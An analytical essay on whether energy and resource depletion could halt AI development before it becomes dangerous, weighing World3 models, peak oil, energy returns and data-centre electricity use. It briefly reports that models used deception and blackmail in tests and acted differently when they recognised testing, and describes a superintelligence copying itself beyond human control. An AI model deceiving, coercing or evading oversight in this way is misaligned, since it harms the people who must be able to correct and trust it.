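# Whether resource depletion could lead humanity to restrain AI before it becomes dangerous

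## The argument, the counterargument and the terms they use

Some writers on energy and ecology expect industrial economies to run short of fuel, minerals or water within decades. A few of them see this as a reason for hope about artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems run on electricity and computer chips, which both depend on long industrial supply chains. These writers argue that if the supply chains weaken soon enough, AI will stall before it can do irreversible harm.

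The idea combines two literatures that seldom overlap. Writers on limits to growth hold that an economy drawing on finite resources cannot expand forever, and writers on AI risk worry that people will build systems they cannot control. No book or paper sets out the combined argument in full. It appears in podcasts, forum posts and comment threads, often in a sentence or two, and people who hope that depletion will restrain AI do not always mean the same thing.

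### Who has put the argument

Nate Hagens gave one of the shortest versions of the argument in a 2024 episode of The Great Simplification, his podcast on energy, ecology and the economy. His guest, Daniel Schmachtenberger, said AI companies were racing for supremacy because they believed nobody could stop the race, even though some of their own leaders thought it might kill everyone. Hagens said he expected the world to "run into energy and other limits" first. He added that he deferred to Schmachtenberger on AI, so his remark is more a hunch from someone who studies energy than a forecast about AI.

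Corentin Biteau had already made the link at more length in *The great energy descent* (2022), an essay on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. He argued that man-made threats of extinction, including AI, arise only in a society that uses a great deal of energy. A long decline in energy supply might therefore make humanity safer, and he was not sure that people should prevent it at all costs. He put the chance of an "energy descent" in the coming decades above 85 percent, but gave no estimate for its effect on AI, referring only to "some scenarios." In 2025 a newcomer to LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, asked for such an estimate in *What is the probability that future AI development will be seriously delayed*. One commenter pointed out that oil mostly powers vehicles and is rarely used to generate electricity.

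Michael D.B. Harvey, a London psychologist and former technology entrepreneur, wrote *The Age of Humachines* (2024) about "humachination," his word for the fusion of humans and machines that AI makes possible. Harvey hopes that resource constraints will hinder this fusion before it is complete, according to Dave Rollo, a policy specialist at the Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy (CASSE), who calls this "an ironic salvation" in *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*. CASSE, which published the American edition of Harvey's book, writes in *The Age of Humachines Is Listed among Kirkus Reviews’ Best Indie Books* that limits to growth "may be the last defense." Harvey mainly worries about people merging with machines, whereas Rollo mainly worries about a machine that outthinks people, so Harvey's argument would need some adapting to address Rollo's concern.

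In a comment on Rollo's 2026 article, a reader named Kirsten Stade wrote that for a while she had thought the depletion of cheap energy might "save" us by leaving too little for data centers. She no longer thinks so, because she believes AI is moving too fast and the "tech oligarchs" will get first claim on whatever energy remains.

Hagens has shifted too, though less completely. In November 2025 he recorded a conversation with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Soares had just published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a book warning about superintelligence, which Soares defines as AI that is better than every human at every mental task. In that episode of The Great Simplification (2025), Hagens listed fragile supply chains, waning international cooperation and an apparent investment bubble,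 and asked whether such constraints could act as a "natural guardrail." Soares replied that he would happily take the extra time if supply chains collapsed, although humanity should perhaps have found another way to pause.

By early 2026 Hagens was telling his audience that AI was "changing the calculus" of everything else he studied. In *A Country of Geniuses* (2026) he still faulted Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for writing a long essay on AI's dangers with almost nothing about energy, water or materials. But he also suggested, in what he called partly speculation, that indebted governments now saw AI as their last way to keep their economies growing and had committed themselves to an "AI or bust" path. He still takes limits to growth seriously, and The Great Simplification released an episode on November 6, 2026 about whether global growth is approaching its end.

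### The five premises

None of these people lays the reasoning out step by step. Put in order, it needs five premises:

1. Depletion will bite hard. The using up of oil, ores or groundwater will cause shortages bad enough to shrink economies or upend their politics, beyond the ordinary rise and fall of prices.
2. It will bite before AI is dangerous. A shortage in 2050 does nothing about a system that somebody builds in 2030.
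3. It will stop AI. Either developers will no longer be able to get the energy, parts or money they need, or societies that could go on building will decide against it.
4. The restraint will reach the most advanced AI everywhere. Closing some data centers in some countries is not enough if a better-supplied company or state carries on.
5. It will last. If development resumes after a few years, the danger resumes with it, unless people have used the time to make AI safe.

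The full conclusion depends on all five premises, which together are less likely to be true than any one of them. If each premise has an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent (0.8⁵). The 80 percent figure is only illustrative, but Biteau's 85 percent bears mainly on the first premise, so it settles little about AI on its own.

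Laying out the premises also shows where people disagree. Stade still expects energy supplies to run down, so she accepts the first premise. She questions the second with her remark about speed and the third with her remark about who gets the remaining energy. Hagens raised a problem with the fourth when he told Soares that the danger would remain if everyone in the United States agreed to stop but China continued. Soares questioned the third and the fifth. He said that a leading AI system uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human being runs on about as much as a large light bulb, so no natural law requires AI to use as much as it does now. He added that the dot-com crash may have slowed the internet a little but did not prevent it.

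Someone who hopes only for a delay does not need the fifth premise. Soares would welcome a delay. *But won’t we run out of data*, a page on the website for his book with Yudkowsky, leaves open the possibility of "a respite of some sort" before superintelligence.

The main counterargument is that even if resources ran short, people would turn to AI rather than restrain it. They would want the best planner they could get, so by the time shortages might have led them to restrain AI, they would already have put a capable system in charge of allocating energy, food, materials and money. As scarcity worsened, they would rely on it more, until switching it off would itself cause serious harm.

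### Depletion, scarcity and two ways of losing a technology

Depletion means using up a stock, such as oil, ores or groundwater, faster than nature renews it or people replace it. Biteau's main example is oil. Companies pump the best and most accessible oil first, so the rest is harder and more expensive to extract, even though plenty is left.

Scarcity is a shortage that people feel as high prices, rationing or lost output, whether or not the stock is physically running out. American data centers face scarcity without depletion. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, explains that the United States has the electricity to power them but struggles to get it where they need it. Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, adds that high-voltage transformers, the made-to-order equipment that every large power network needs, have recently taken five years or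 more to arrive. Manufacturers could make more of them but hesitate because they built too much capacity around 2000 and had to close plants when demand fell.

A forced loss occurs when a technology lapses because the energy, materials or institutions it needs are no longer available. North Korea's farms relied on electric irrigation pumps, and when Soviet aid ended and energy imports collapsed in the 1990s, there was too little power to run them, although nobody had decided against using them. The definition includes institutions because a technology can also lapse when banks stop lending or trading partners stop shipping parts.

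Chosen restraint means that a society could keep building a technology but decides to limit, pause or abandon it. For example, New York State's 2026 moratorium on new data centers was a political decision, regardless of the state of the power grid.

Dangerous power is the ability of AI systems to cause large harms that people can no longer prevent or reverse. Rollo reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, expects that a superintelligent system could copy itself across the internet and that people who lost control of it would never regain it. The definition does not require superintelligence, though. Amodei's essay, as Hagens summarizes it, also warns that AI could help a person without expert training make a biological weapon, and people could not undo the resulting epidemic. Lost jobs and political polarization are serious, but they fall outside the definition as long as people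 can still correct them. The threshold for dangerous power affects the second premise because a lower threshold means that AI would reach it sooner.

Horton, who worked on energy policy for the British government, makes nearly the same distinction between forced loss and chosen restraint in describing three possible futures for American AI. In the first, companies invest in enough power to keep growing. In the second, the country decides that training more capable models is not a priority, perhaps as part of a global agreement. In the third, growth slows "without anyone deciding it should." This slowdown is less severe than a loss, but it too is forced by circumstances.

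Cases that look mixed can be classified by asking whether the society could have kept the technology going. Suppose a government in a power shortage rations electricity and puts data centers behind hospitals and farms. This is chosen restraint caused by scarcity, because the government could have sent the available electricity to the data centers. If the power stations had stopped for lack of fuel, the result would be forced loss.

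The distinction matters because forced loss and chosen restraint need different evidence. The case for forced loss depends on how much power, copper and chipmaking AI needs, how severe a shortage would have to be before even the richest buyers went without, and whether better methods could reduce those needs faster than supply falls. The case for chosen restraint has to show, from politics and history, that societies under pressure have given up useful technologies they could have kept, and that their rivals did the same. Evidence for one may not support the other. For example, a five-year wait for a transformer does not show that anybody wants less AI, nor would a moratorium in a state with spare power show that AI is short of resources. A wealthy company can also outbid other users for scarce electricity, but it cannot simply pay to be exempt from a ban, although it may lobby against one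 or build in another state.

Harvey's hope involves both forced loss and voluntary restraint. Rollo's summary of the book describes forced loss, with constraints stopping the technologists whatever they want. But in a review of *The Age of Humachines*, Ware (2026) quotes the book's epilogue, which calls for "the self-discipline to say 'enough is enough.'" This implies a choice, since people don't need self-discipline to give up what they can no longer have. In *Techno Dystopia and the Age of Humachines with Michael D.B. Harvey* (2025), an episode of PGAP's podcast from the post-growth movement, the hosts likewise present his alternative as degrowth and a steady-state economy. Degrowth is a program of planned cuts in energy and material use in rich countries. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that policies from this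 tradition could reduce AI's risks.

### AI in late 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Soares told Hagens that companies make one by filling a data center with specialized chips that hold roughly a trillion adjustable numbers and assembling a data set of similar size. An automated process then repeatedly nudges the numbers in whatever direction makes the model slightly better at its task. Soares said such a training run takes about a year. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the run. Researchers keep finding methods that reach the same ability with fewer operations, which is known as algorithmic progress.

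Nobody writes an AI model's behavior line by line, so its developers learn what it can do only after building it, and sometimes it surprises them. According to Hagens, Amodei's essay reports that models have used deception and blackmail in Anthropic's tests, and that they can recognize when they are being tested and behave differently.

Current frontier models can converse fluently, write software and work through long computer tasks with little supervision. According to Rollo, Anthropic's model Claude already writes about 80 percent of the company's code. That figure is relevant to the second premise because AI that helps build its successors could become dangerously powerful sooner.

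Rollo names four frontier companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI (now SpaceXAI). All of them are American or American-owned, but Hagens sees the larger race as between the United States and China. The companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in every kind of mental work. Horton cites an estimate that AI companies spend $800 billion a year on data centers.

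AI data centers are ordinary heavy industry. Hagens lists silicon, copper, cooling systems, water, concrete and transmission lines among their needs, much of it from supply chains that political conflict could cut. Stargate, a campus for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, should draw 1.2 gigawatts at its peak, which Gillett says is as much as 313,000 typical American family homes use. Horton uses a projection that American AI data centers will grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 by 2030. At the same pace, they would need 500 gigawatts by 2035 and use more electricity in a year than all American customers now buy.

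## Whether depletion would bite hard, and whether it would come before dangerous AI

Depletion can restrain AI only if it seriously damages industrial economies before AI becomes dangerous. People have been forecasting such damage for more than fifty years, long enough to compare earlier forecasts with what happened. The most detailed forecasts come from World3, a computer model of the world economy, and the most confident came from the peak oil movement of the 2000s, whose members expected world oil production to peak soon and then decline permanently.

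### How World3 produces a decline

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built the World3 computer model for the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972). It simulates population, industry, farming, pollution and nonrenewable resources from 1900 to 2100. It treats the world as one economy and combines all ores and fuels into one stock.

In the "standard run," which assumes no great change in how people live, the decline starts in the mines and oil fields. As industry grows, it uses up ore and fuel faster. As the deposits thin out, each ton takes more drills, trucks and power to extract, and companies that buy this equipment have less to spend on new factories. Eventually new investment no longer replaces the factories that wear out, and the industrial base shrinks. Farming and services then decline too, because they have come to depend on industry for fertilizer, pesticides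 and energy. The MIT team also lists computers among the industrial goods that farms and services need.

Depletion can cause trouble before the ore runs out, because each additional ton costs more to extract.

Even a large stock also runs out surprisingly fast when use grows. The MIT team assumed that in 1970 the world had enough resources for 250 years at that year's rate of use, which they considered optimistic. But if use grows at a yearly rate g, a supply that would last R years at constant use lasts only ln(1 + gR)/g years. At 4 percent growth, for example, a 250-year supply lasts about 60 years and a 500-year supply about 76, so doubling the stock adds only about 16 years.

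When the team doubled the resource stock, industry grew for longer, until rising pollution ended growth instead. In another run they added nuclear power and enough recycling to cut the newly mined material needed per unit of output to a quarter. That run had no resource shortages, but pollution still stopped growth. So the model is stronger evidence for decline than for depletion as its cause. The cause matters even to someone who only wants AI to slow down, because it affects when the slowdown would come.

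The MIT team wrote that the exact timing was "not meaningful" and that none of the runs was a prediction, although they were confident that growth would stop within a century. They did not try to model how people would behave once decline set in, and they considered each run valid only up to the point where growth ends. The runs therefore leave out who gets the remaining energy and materials, which matters a great deal for AI.

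### What happened when researchers compared the model with data

*Update to Limits to Growth* (Herrington 2021) compared four scenarios from the 2004 version of the World3 model with real data. "Business as usual" ends in collapse because resources run down. A second scenario doubles the resources and ends in collapse from pollution, which Herrington reads as the model's equivalent of climate change. "Comprehensive technology" adds technical progress of 4 percent a year and ends in a moderate decline because the technology becomes too expensive. In "stabilized world," people also choose smaller families and limit industrial output, and human welfare stays high.

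Herrington gathered figures on ten variables, including population, food, industrial output, pollution and remaining resources, mostly from United Nations agencies and the World Bank. For each variable, she measured how far each scenario's latest value was from the real one, how much their rates of change differed, and how large the typical gap had been since about 1990. A scenario scored a point if it came closest and, with one exception, stayed within margins she had set in advance (20 percent for the values and 50 percent for the rate of change). Tied scenarios each scored a point.

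In Herrington's study, the comprehensive technology scenario scored seven points, doubled resources six, business as usual four and stabilized world three. For two of the variables, no scenario fitted well enough. Growth halts within a decade or so of the study in both of the leading scenarios, but only one then collapses. Herrington left open which scenario the world was following.

The result supports the AI argument less than it might seem to. Neither of the two leading scenarios is the one in which depletion causes the collapse. Her data on remaining resources also could not distinguish the scenario with the ordinary resource stock from the one with the doubled stock, because she measured what was left as a fraction of the starting amount, and the two scenarios follow the same curve on that scale. She notes that the scenarios barely diverge before 2020. A model can match the data well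 during a period of growth and still be wrong about what comes next.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *What is the probability that future AI development will be seriously delayed* added that her count gives carbon dioxide and spending on education equal weight, though they hardly matter equally to whether civilization declines. He praised her honesty about the small differences between scenarios but did not think anyone could infer a high probability of collapse from them.

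Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, went further and changed the model to fit the data. They chose 35 of its parameters and eight sets of data, most of them covering the past 50 years. A program varied one parameter at a time, kept whichever value brought the model closest to the data, and repeated this until the improvements became tiny. This reduced the overall error by 18 percent compared with business as usual. In the new run, industrial output peaks at about the time of the study, and depletion causes a general collapse between 2024 and 2030.

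That would put scarcity ahead of nearly any forecast of dangerous AI, but most of the improvement in fit came from industrial output and pollution. The fit to resource use, which drives the collapse, became slightly worse, as did the fit to food and human welfare. Some of the new parameter values are also hard to believe. The fraction of the labor force that participates in work rose from 0.75 to 1.02, which would mean more workers than people available to work. The delay before pollution does its damage rose from 20 years to more than 110.

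Nebel and colleagues also ran the program with different starting values for the resource stock. When they started with double the usual stock, the program settled on a figure between the usual and doubled values and fitted the data slightly better than when they started with the usual one. All their runs still ended in overshoot and collapse, but the data evidently do not determine how much there is to deplete. The researchers warned against relying on the timing of the peak.

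Bardi (2025), in *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?*, was less cautious. He took the recalibration as a sign that the cliff was "right in front of us," although he repeated his usual warning that models are not predictions. Two months later, Berndt Warm reported in a guest post on Bardi's blog, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* (Warm, 2026), that he had entered the same parameters into the same program and got the same graph. It showed industrial output collapsing in 2025 or earlier, but Warm noted that "this slump did not occur."

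Warm suspected that the COVID-19 pandemic had distorted the data, so he raised only the resource stock until the model's industrial output matched world motor vehicle production. The best match came at 1.55 trillion tons instead of 1.3 trillion. He also made a separate estimate by extending the trend in fossil fuel production, which gave 1.8 trillion. Warm concedes that he cannot tell which stock is right until he sees vehicle production for 2026 to 2028. But if modelers may add resources each time a predicted slump does not happen, they can keep predicting an imminent collapse after almost any amount of growth.

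Warm also lists the years in which earlier calculations put the peak of world industrial output:

| Published | Calculation | Peak of industrial output |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Standard run | 2010 |
| 1972 | Doubled resources | 2025 |
| 1975 | Reference run | about 2018 |
| 1975 | Doubled resources | about 2035 |
| 2012 | Jorgen Randers, a coauthor of the 1972 book, with renewable energy included | about 2045 |
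| 2023 | Nebel and colleagues | about 2023 |

The earliest of these dates have passed. EFFRA's *Global Industrial Trends and Europe's Position* (2026), a European manufacturing research association's summary of United Nations statistics, reports that world manufacturing grew by nearly 3 percent in 2024. In August 2026, market analysts forecast growth of 3.2 percent for that year and attributed part of it to chips, data centers and AI.

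A missed date does not refute World3's mechanism, and the MIT team never promised a date. Germany's industrial output has been falling since about 2018, which is one reason Warm takes the model seriously. But the hope that depletion will restrain AI depends on timing. World3 can support the premise that depletion will have severe effects at some point this century, but it cannot show that this will happen before dangerous AI, which may be only a few years away.

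### Prices, substitutes and renewable energy

Economists attacked World3 as soon as it appeared, mainly because it has no prices. Carl Kaysen and Robert Solow argued that when a material runs short, its price rises, so people use less of it, look for more and invent substitutes. Herrington replies that Solow expected voters to demand higher taxes on scarce resources, whereas governments still subsidize fossil fuels heavily. This is a fair point about taxes, but prices can rise without them. Her better answer is that the scenarios with very fast technical progress also end in decline unless people change their priorities.

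William Nordhaus, another economist who later won a Nobel Prize, complained that "not a single relationship or variable is drawn from actual data." Herrington answers in her Harvard thesis, *Update to Limits to Growth* (2020, written as Gaya Branderhorst), that the MIT team did use historical data to set the model's numerical values, though it did not fit the equations statistically. She concedes that small parameter changes can shift a run's path considerably, but such changes did not remove the overshoot and collapse in the cases another researcher reran.

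The thesis also discusses a bet that the ecologist Paul Ehrlich made with the economist Julian Simon in 1980. Ehrlich bet that scarcity would make a basket of five commodities more expensive by 1990, and he lost. Herrington correctly points out that Ehrlich would have won over some other ten-year periods, and that nobody from the MIT team took part. The bet was a poor test of World3, and it mostly shows that a decade of prices is weak evidence about depletion.

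The objection about renewable energy seems more serious now than in 1972. World3 does not model renewable energy separately. In its scenarios, people can use nonrenewable resources more efficiently but cannot replace them with sunlight and wind. The LessWrong commenter thought this omission was reasonable in 1972 and indefensible in the 2020s. He estimated that people could in principle tap 170,000 terawatts of sunlight, while total human energy use is less than 20 terawatts. He also said that only 47 of the 632 gigawatts of generating capacity the world had added in the previous year were nonrenewable. An economy that runs on sunlight does not use up its energy source, though it still needs metals.

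The commenter thought a fully renewable grid would still be unrealistically hard and expensive to run without plenty of hydropower or geothermal energy. Warm is gloomier, putting renewables at about 17 percent of world energy supply and saying that so far people have mostly added them on top of fossil fuels. He thinks they might turn out to be only a "range extender" for an industrial system that still depends on fossil fuels to make the panels and turbines. Even so, he cites Randers's expectation that renewables will make the decline much gentler than the one in World3.

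Corentin Biteau, whose essay on energy descent appeared earlier, makes the best case against relying on prices. He argues that economists expect prices to rise slowly and steadily, giving everyone time to adapt, whereas the oil price swings between too high for buyers and too low for producers. After a few of these swings, companies hesitate to build a plant that takes thirty years to pay off. By Biteau's count, oil price spikes preceded or coincided with 10 of the 12 US recessions since the Second World War. This is good evidence that expensive energy can hurt the economy, although other things contributed to those recessions. But the economy recovered each time, and the argument that depletion could restrain AI depends on damage that lasts or keeps getting worse.

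### Why falling energy returns matter little at first

The more careful versions of the argument concern net energy, which is what remains after the energy industry's own use. Energy return on investment (EROI) is the energy a source yields divided by the energy used to obtain it. Of every unit produced, 1/EROI goes back into production, which leaves 1 − 1/EROI.

| EROI | Share left for other uses | Gross output needed to deliver 100 units |
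|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 105 |
| 10 | 90% | 111 |
| 5 | 80% | 125 |
| 2 | 50% | 200 |

When EROI falls from 20 to 10, the rest of society loses only five percentage points of the energy produced. It loses another ten points when EROI falls from 10 to 5, and another thirty when it falls from 5 to 2. At an EROI of 1, no energy is left for it. Writers on energy call this the net energy cliff. The decline in World3 has the same shape, with extraction taking up a little more capital each year for decades and then, quite suddenly, too much.

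This shape explains how two reasonable people can disagree about whether the same decline in EROI matters. If oil's EROI falls from 30 to 15, consumers may hardly notice, because the share of energy left for them falls only from 97 to 93 percent. Someone who extends the trend, however, sees that net energy will eventually drop steeply. Nebel and colleagues cite the steady decline in oil's EROI as a sign that fossil fuels are gradually running down, and it probably is one, but it does not show that the steep drop is close.

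How close it is depends on what researchers count. In 2019 Paul Brockway and colleagues estimated that fossil fuels return about 30 units of energy for each unit used to produce them, measured at the mine or the well. The figure falls to about 6 when measured where people use the energy, as gasoline or electricity. For wind, a 2010 review by Ida Kubiszewski and colleagues found an average of about 20 across studies of working turbines.

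The dispute over solar power is sharper. Ferruccio Ferroni and Robert Hopkirk calculated in 2016 that solar panels in Switzerland produce only 0.8 units of energy over their lifetime for every unit they use. Marco Raugei and colleagues reexamined the same case, found what they considered errors and inconsistencies in the method, and calculated a return of about 7 to 10 units. Part of the disagreement is about what to count as energy used, such as the energy behind wages, financing and backup supply.

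These estimates are several years old, and manufacturers have improved solar panels since. They are also not all measured at the same point, so the gap between 30 for fossil fuels and 7 for solar does not mean that civilization is about to lose most of its energy. Solar panels deliver electricity directly, whereas a power station wastes much of the energy in its fuel. At an EROI of 7, about 86 percent of the output is left over, slightly more than the 83 percent left from fossil fuels at Brockway's figure of 6. A solar economy would be impossible if Ferroni and Hopkirk were right, but Raugei and colleagues are probably closer. In that case, moving to renewables need not push the world over the cliff, although building panels, turbines and storage would take a lot of energy up front, which they would return over decades.

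### A singularity enthusiast who gave up because of peak oil

KMO, who hosts the C-Realm Podcast, was enthusiastic in the 1990s and early 2000s about the technological singularity, a point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and makes the future impossible to predict. In KMO (2026), *I’ve Started Saying “The Singularity” Without Irony*, he describes how he dropped the idea and why he has taken it up again.

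In early 2007 KMO interviewed Dmitry Orlov, who introduced him to the view that industrial society was heading for a fast collapse. The claim that conventional oil production had peaked in 2005 convinced him. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was forecasting that AI would reach human level only in the late 2020s. KMO reasoned that if fuel shortages were already starting, research laboratories would not survive another twenty years. The financial crisis of 2008 seemed to confirm this, and he soon stopped raising the singularity with his guests.

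His reasoning was sound given what he believed. The dates he had predicted put scarcity two decades before AI. But he was wrong about how severe scarcity would be. He now thinks the peak oil movement was largely right about conventional oil but "catastrophically wrong" about what came next. By his account, conventional output never rose above its 2005 and 2006 level, but fracking and horizontal drilling in shale started a glut that is still going on.

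He is essentially right about conventional oil, although the date of the peak depends on the definition. The International Energy Agency put the peak of conventional crude at 2006 in one annual outlook and at 2008 in a later one. His account of shale agrees with figures from Warm, who has no wish to play down depletion. Warm finds that world output of crude oil and condensate, a light liquid that comes up with natural gas, had two nearly equal peaks, in November 2018 and August 2025. Total output therefore kept rising for more than a decade after the supposed peak.

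Warm also offers a possible reply for believers in peak oil. He attributes the high level of world output almost entirely to the Permian Basin in the United States, where companies extract oil by fracking, and he expects production there to start falling from 2026. If he is right, shale only postponed the peak, by about twenty years.

In those twenty years, though, AI went from a research topic that many people ignored to the systems described earlier. Oil also remained affordable. KMO notes that Brent crude cost $91 a barrel in mid-2026, even with the Strait of Hormuz blockaded, compared with $75 in July 2006, or about $123 in 2026 money by his estimate.

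KMO now uses "the singularity" in a narrower sense, to mean machines taking over most of the thinking that decides what people research, finance, build and govern. He is nearly certain that this will happen if the world avoids a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war for the next dozen years or so. He does not expect to upload his mind or live forever, and he is not sure that the change will be good for people.

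His story is only one case, and an optimist who ignored peak oil would have been right for reasons that might not hold next time. But it shows how easily someone can mistake a crisis with other causes for evidence of depletion. The crash of 2008 began with bad mortgages, and expensive oil may have made it worse, but industry did not run out of fuel. Anyone who now sees Germany's industrial troubles as confirming The Limits to Growth has to separate the effects of depletion from those of Chinese competition, politics and the loss of Russian gas.

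### Staniford's ordering of problems

Stuart Staniford, a computer scientist who blogged about oil and climate, compared the same dangers in 2010 and disagreed with the view KMO then held. He listed the financial crisis, peak oil, climate change and the singularity, in that order. He thought each would have its main impact later than the one before it and would be a more fundamental threat to humanity.

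Staniford thought it almost inconceivable that oil production would peak later than about 2030, and he took this physical constraint more seriously than the debts of 2008, which people could renegotiate. But he thought rich societies wasted so much energy that they could adapt by using oil a few percent more efficiently each year. People could ride scooters to work instead of driving large cars, and hold meetings by video instead of flying. Drivers would also notice a shortage at the pump, so nobody could ignore it for long. He thought the real danger was that governments would fight over the remaining oil instead of adapting.

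He considered machine intelligence the more serious problem because the usual remedy, invention, would make it worse. Engineers can respond to expensive oil or a warming climate by inventing something better, but each improvement in AI could leave more people without work or a stake in society. If machines could do everything people do, he expected employers to need nobody. Solving the energy problem through more innovation might only make this happen sooner, and he doubted that expensive oil would slow automation.

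The hopeful argument needs oil to peak before AI becomes dangerous, and the peak to do enough damage to prevent AI. Staniford expected only the first, and even that now looks doubtful. He thought Kurzweil's timetable was too fast because in 2010 nobody knew how to give a machine the flexibility of human reasoning. Sixteen years later, frontier models show a good deal of that flexibility, and world oil output in August 2025 was close to its all-time high, according to Warm's figures.

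### Which would come first

On the forecasting site Metaculus, a question about when the first general AI will become public has had a median answer of 2033, with the middle half of forecasts running from 2028 to 2045. To qualify, a system has to do well on difficult tests, pass as human in a two-hour conversation with a judge who is trying to catch it out, and assemble a model car with robotic limbs. An AI could become dangerous without being able to assemble a model car, so the danger might come before the forecast date. It could also come later, if developers keep control of the first general systems.

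Predicted dates for scarcity vary more. Nebel and colleagues put the collapse between 2024 and 2030, the two leading scenarios in Herrington's study have growth stopping by about the early 2030s, and Randers expected industry to peak around 2045. People who trust prices and renewables to prevent shortages may think that no lasting decline will come. Even if output does peak, it would still be near its record high just afterward, and it might take years of decline before the richest companies in the world could no longer buy what they needed.

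A simple model makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that severe scarcity has a constant yearly risk s of starting, that dangerous AI has a constant yearly risk d of arriving, and that neither affects the other. The chance that neither has happened after t years is e^(−(s+d)t). If scarcity starts at that moment, AI must still hold off for another L years so that the shortage has time to take effect, and the chance of that is e^(−dL). Adding up over all possible starting dates gives the chance that scarcity comes at least L years before dangerous AI:

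[s/(s+d)] · e^(−dL)

A yearly risk equals 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the median waiting time. A median of 25 years for scarcity, which is a guess toward the later end of the published dates, gives s = 0.028. The Metaculus median of 7 years for dangerous AI gives d = 0.099. With these values, scarcity has a 22 percent chance of coming first and a 13 percent chance of coming at least five years before dangerous AI.

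These inputs are illustrative, and the answer changes a good deal with them:

| Median wait for scarcity | Median wait for dangerous AI | Scarcity comes first | At least 5 years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 7 years | 22% | 13% |
| 10 years | 7 years | 41% | 25% |
| 25 years | 20 years | 44% | 37% |
| 25 years | 3 years | 11% | 3% |

Someone who expects AI to progress slowly can therefore give the second premise decent odds without being pessimistic about oil. Someone who expects dangerous AI within three years should give it very little weight, because even a shortage that started tomorrow would barely have time to take effect. The lead time matters most when AI is close, cutting the odds by more than two thirds if the median forecast for dangerous AI is 3 years away, but by less than a sixth if it is 20.

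All these figures assume the first premise, that severe scarcity will come eventually, because a constant yearly risk makes it nearly certain over a long enough time. A reader who gives that premise only an even chance would halve them, to about 11 percent for scarcity coming before dangerous AI and 7 percent for it coming with a five-year lead.

Assuming a constant risk is a simplification. It suits a sudden event, such as a war that closes a shipping lane, better than depletion, which builds up over decades. With a median of 25 years, it gives scarcity about a one-in-eight chance of starting within the first five. Anyone who expects a slow decline toward 2050 would put that chance lower, while anyone who believes the recalibrated World3 model would put it higher.

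The assumption that scarcity and AI do not affect each other is even more doubtful. Data centers use a great deal of electricity and metal, so a faster AI boom could bring shortages sooner. Better AI might also help engineers find substitutes and delay shortages. Mild scarcity could slow AI before shortages became severe, which would make the hopeful argument more likely to hold than the formula suggests. For instance, if expensive power in 2029 delayed the largest data centers by three years, dangerous AI would also arrive later. The formula leaves out such effects.

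## How severe a shortage would have to be to stop AI

The third premise is that severe scarcity, if it comes before dangerous AI, would stop AI development. How severe a shortage would have to be to force developers to stop depends on which of their needs runs short.

AI developers need electricity, chips, water, capital and skilled people. Chips are made from many materials in a few extraordinarily complicated factories. A rich developer could probably keep getting enough electricity long after losing its supply of new chips, although people who hope depletion will restrain AI mostly talk about energy.

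### How much electricity AI uses

Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was about 1.7 percent of the 28,600 TWh used worldwide, a total given in the IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026*. Much of the data centers' electricity went to ordinary computing such as online storage and video streaming. But consumption by data centers designed for AI rose by 50 percent in 2025, compared with 17 percent for data centers in general.

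The IEA expects data centers to use 950 TWh in 2030. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports a similar figure of roughly 1,000 TWh from the agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026. Either amount would be about 3 percent of the 33,600 TWh that the agency expects the world to consume that year, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centers would account for roughly a tenth of the growth in demand.

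Training a frontier model takes a very small part of this. The electricity for a training run is the number of operations divided by the number a chip performs per second, multiplied by the power each chip draws. The table shows this calculation for a run of 10²⁶ operations. The first column roughly fits Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and the second uses round figures for Nvidia's later Blackwell chips.

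| | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Useful operations per second | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Power per chip, cooling included | 1.4 kW | 2 kW |
| Chip-hours needed | 69 million | 28 million |
| Electricity | 0.097 TWh | 0.056 TWh |
| Share of world electricity in 2025 | 0.0003% | 0.0002% |

This is about the size of a real frontier run. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to a LessWrong user in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. But even a run of 10²⁷ operations would take only 0.002 percent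 of the world's electricity on Blackwell chips.

The number of chips is also modest. About 3,200 Blackwell chips could finish the run in a year, drawing a little over 6 megawatts, roughly the average output of one of the largest offshore wind turbines. Companies normally use many more chips because they want to finish sooner.

The final training run uses only part of the electricity needed to develop a model, because researchers first do experiments to test ideas, many of which fail. If those experiments took ten times as much compute as the final run, the total would be about 0.6 TWh, still only 0.002 percent of world electricity.

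Everyday use takes far more energy, and the amount depends on what people ask for. The IEA calculates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But generating video, reasoning through a hard problem or working as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request. If each of those searches became a task a thousand times as demanding, the total could approach 4,000 TWh, or 14 percent of the world's electricity. A severe shortage could stop AI use on that scale.

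### Halving the world's electricity

Suppose the world's electricity supply fell by half, to 14,300 TWh, roughly what people used in the late 1990s. If data centers kept using as much as they do now, their share would double to 3.4 percent. The training run in the table would use 0.0004 percent of the supply.

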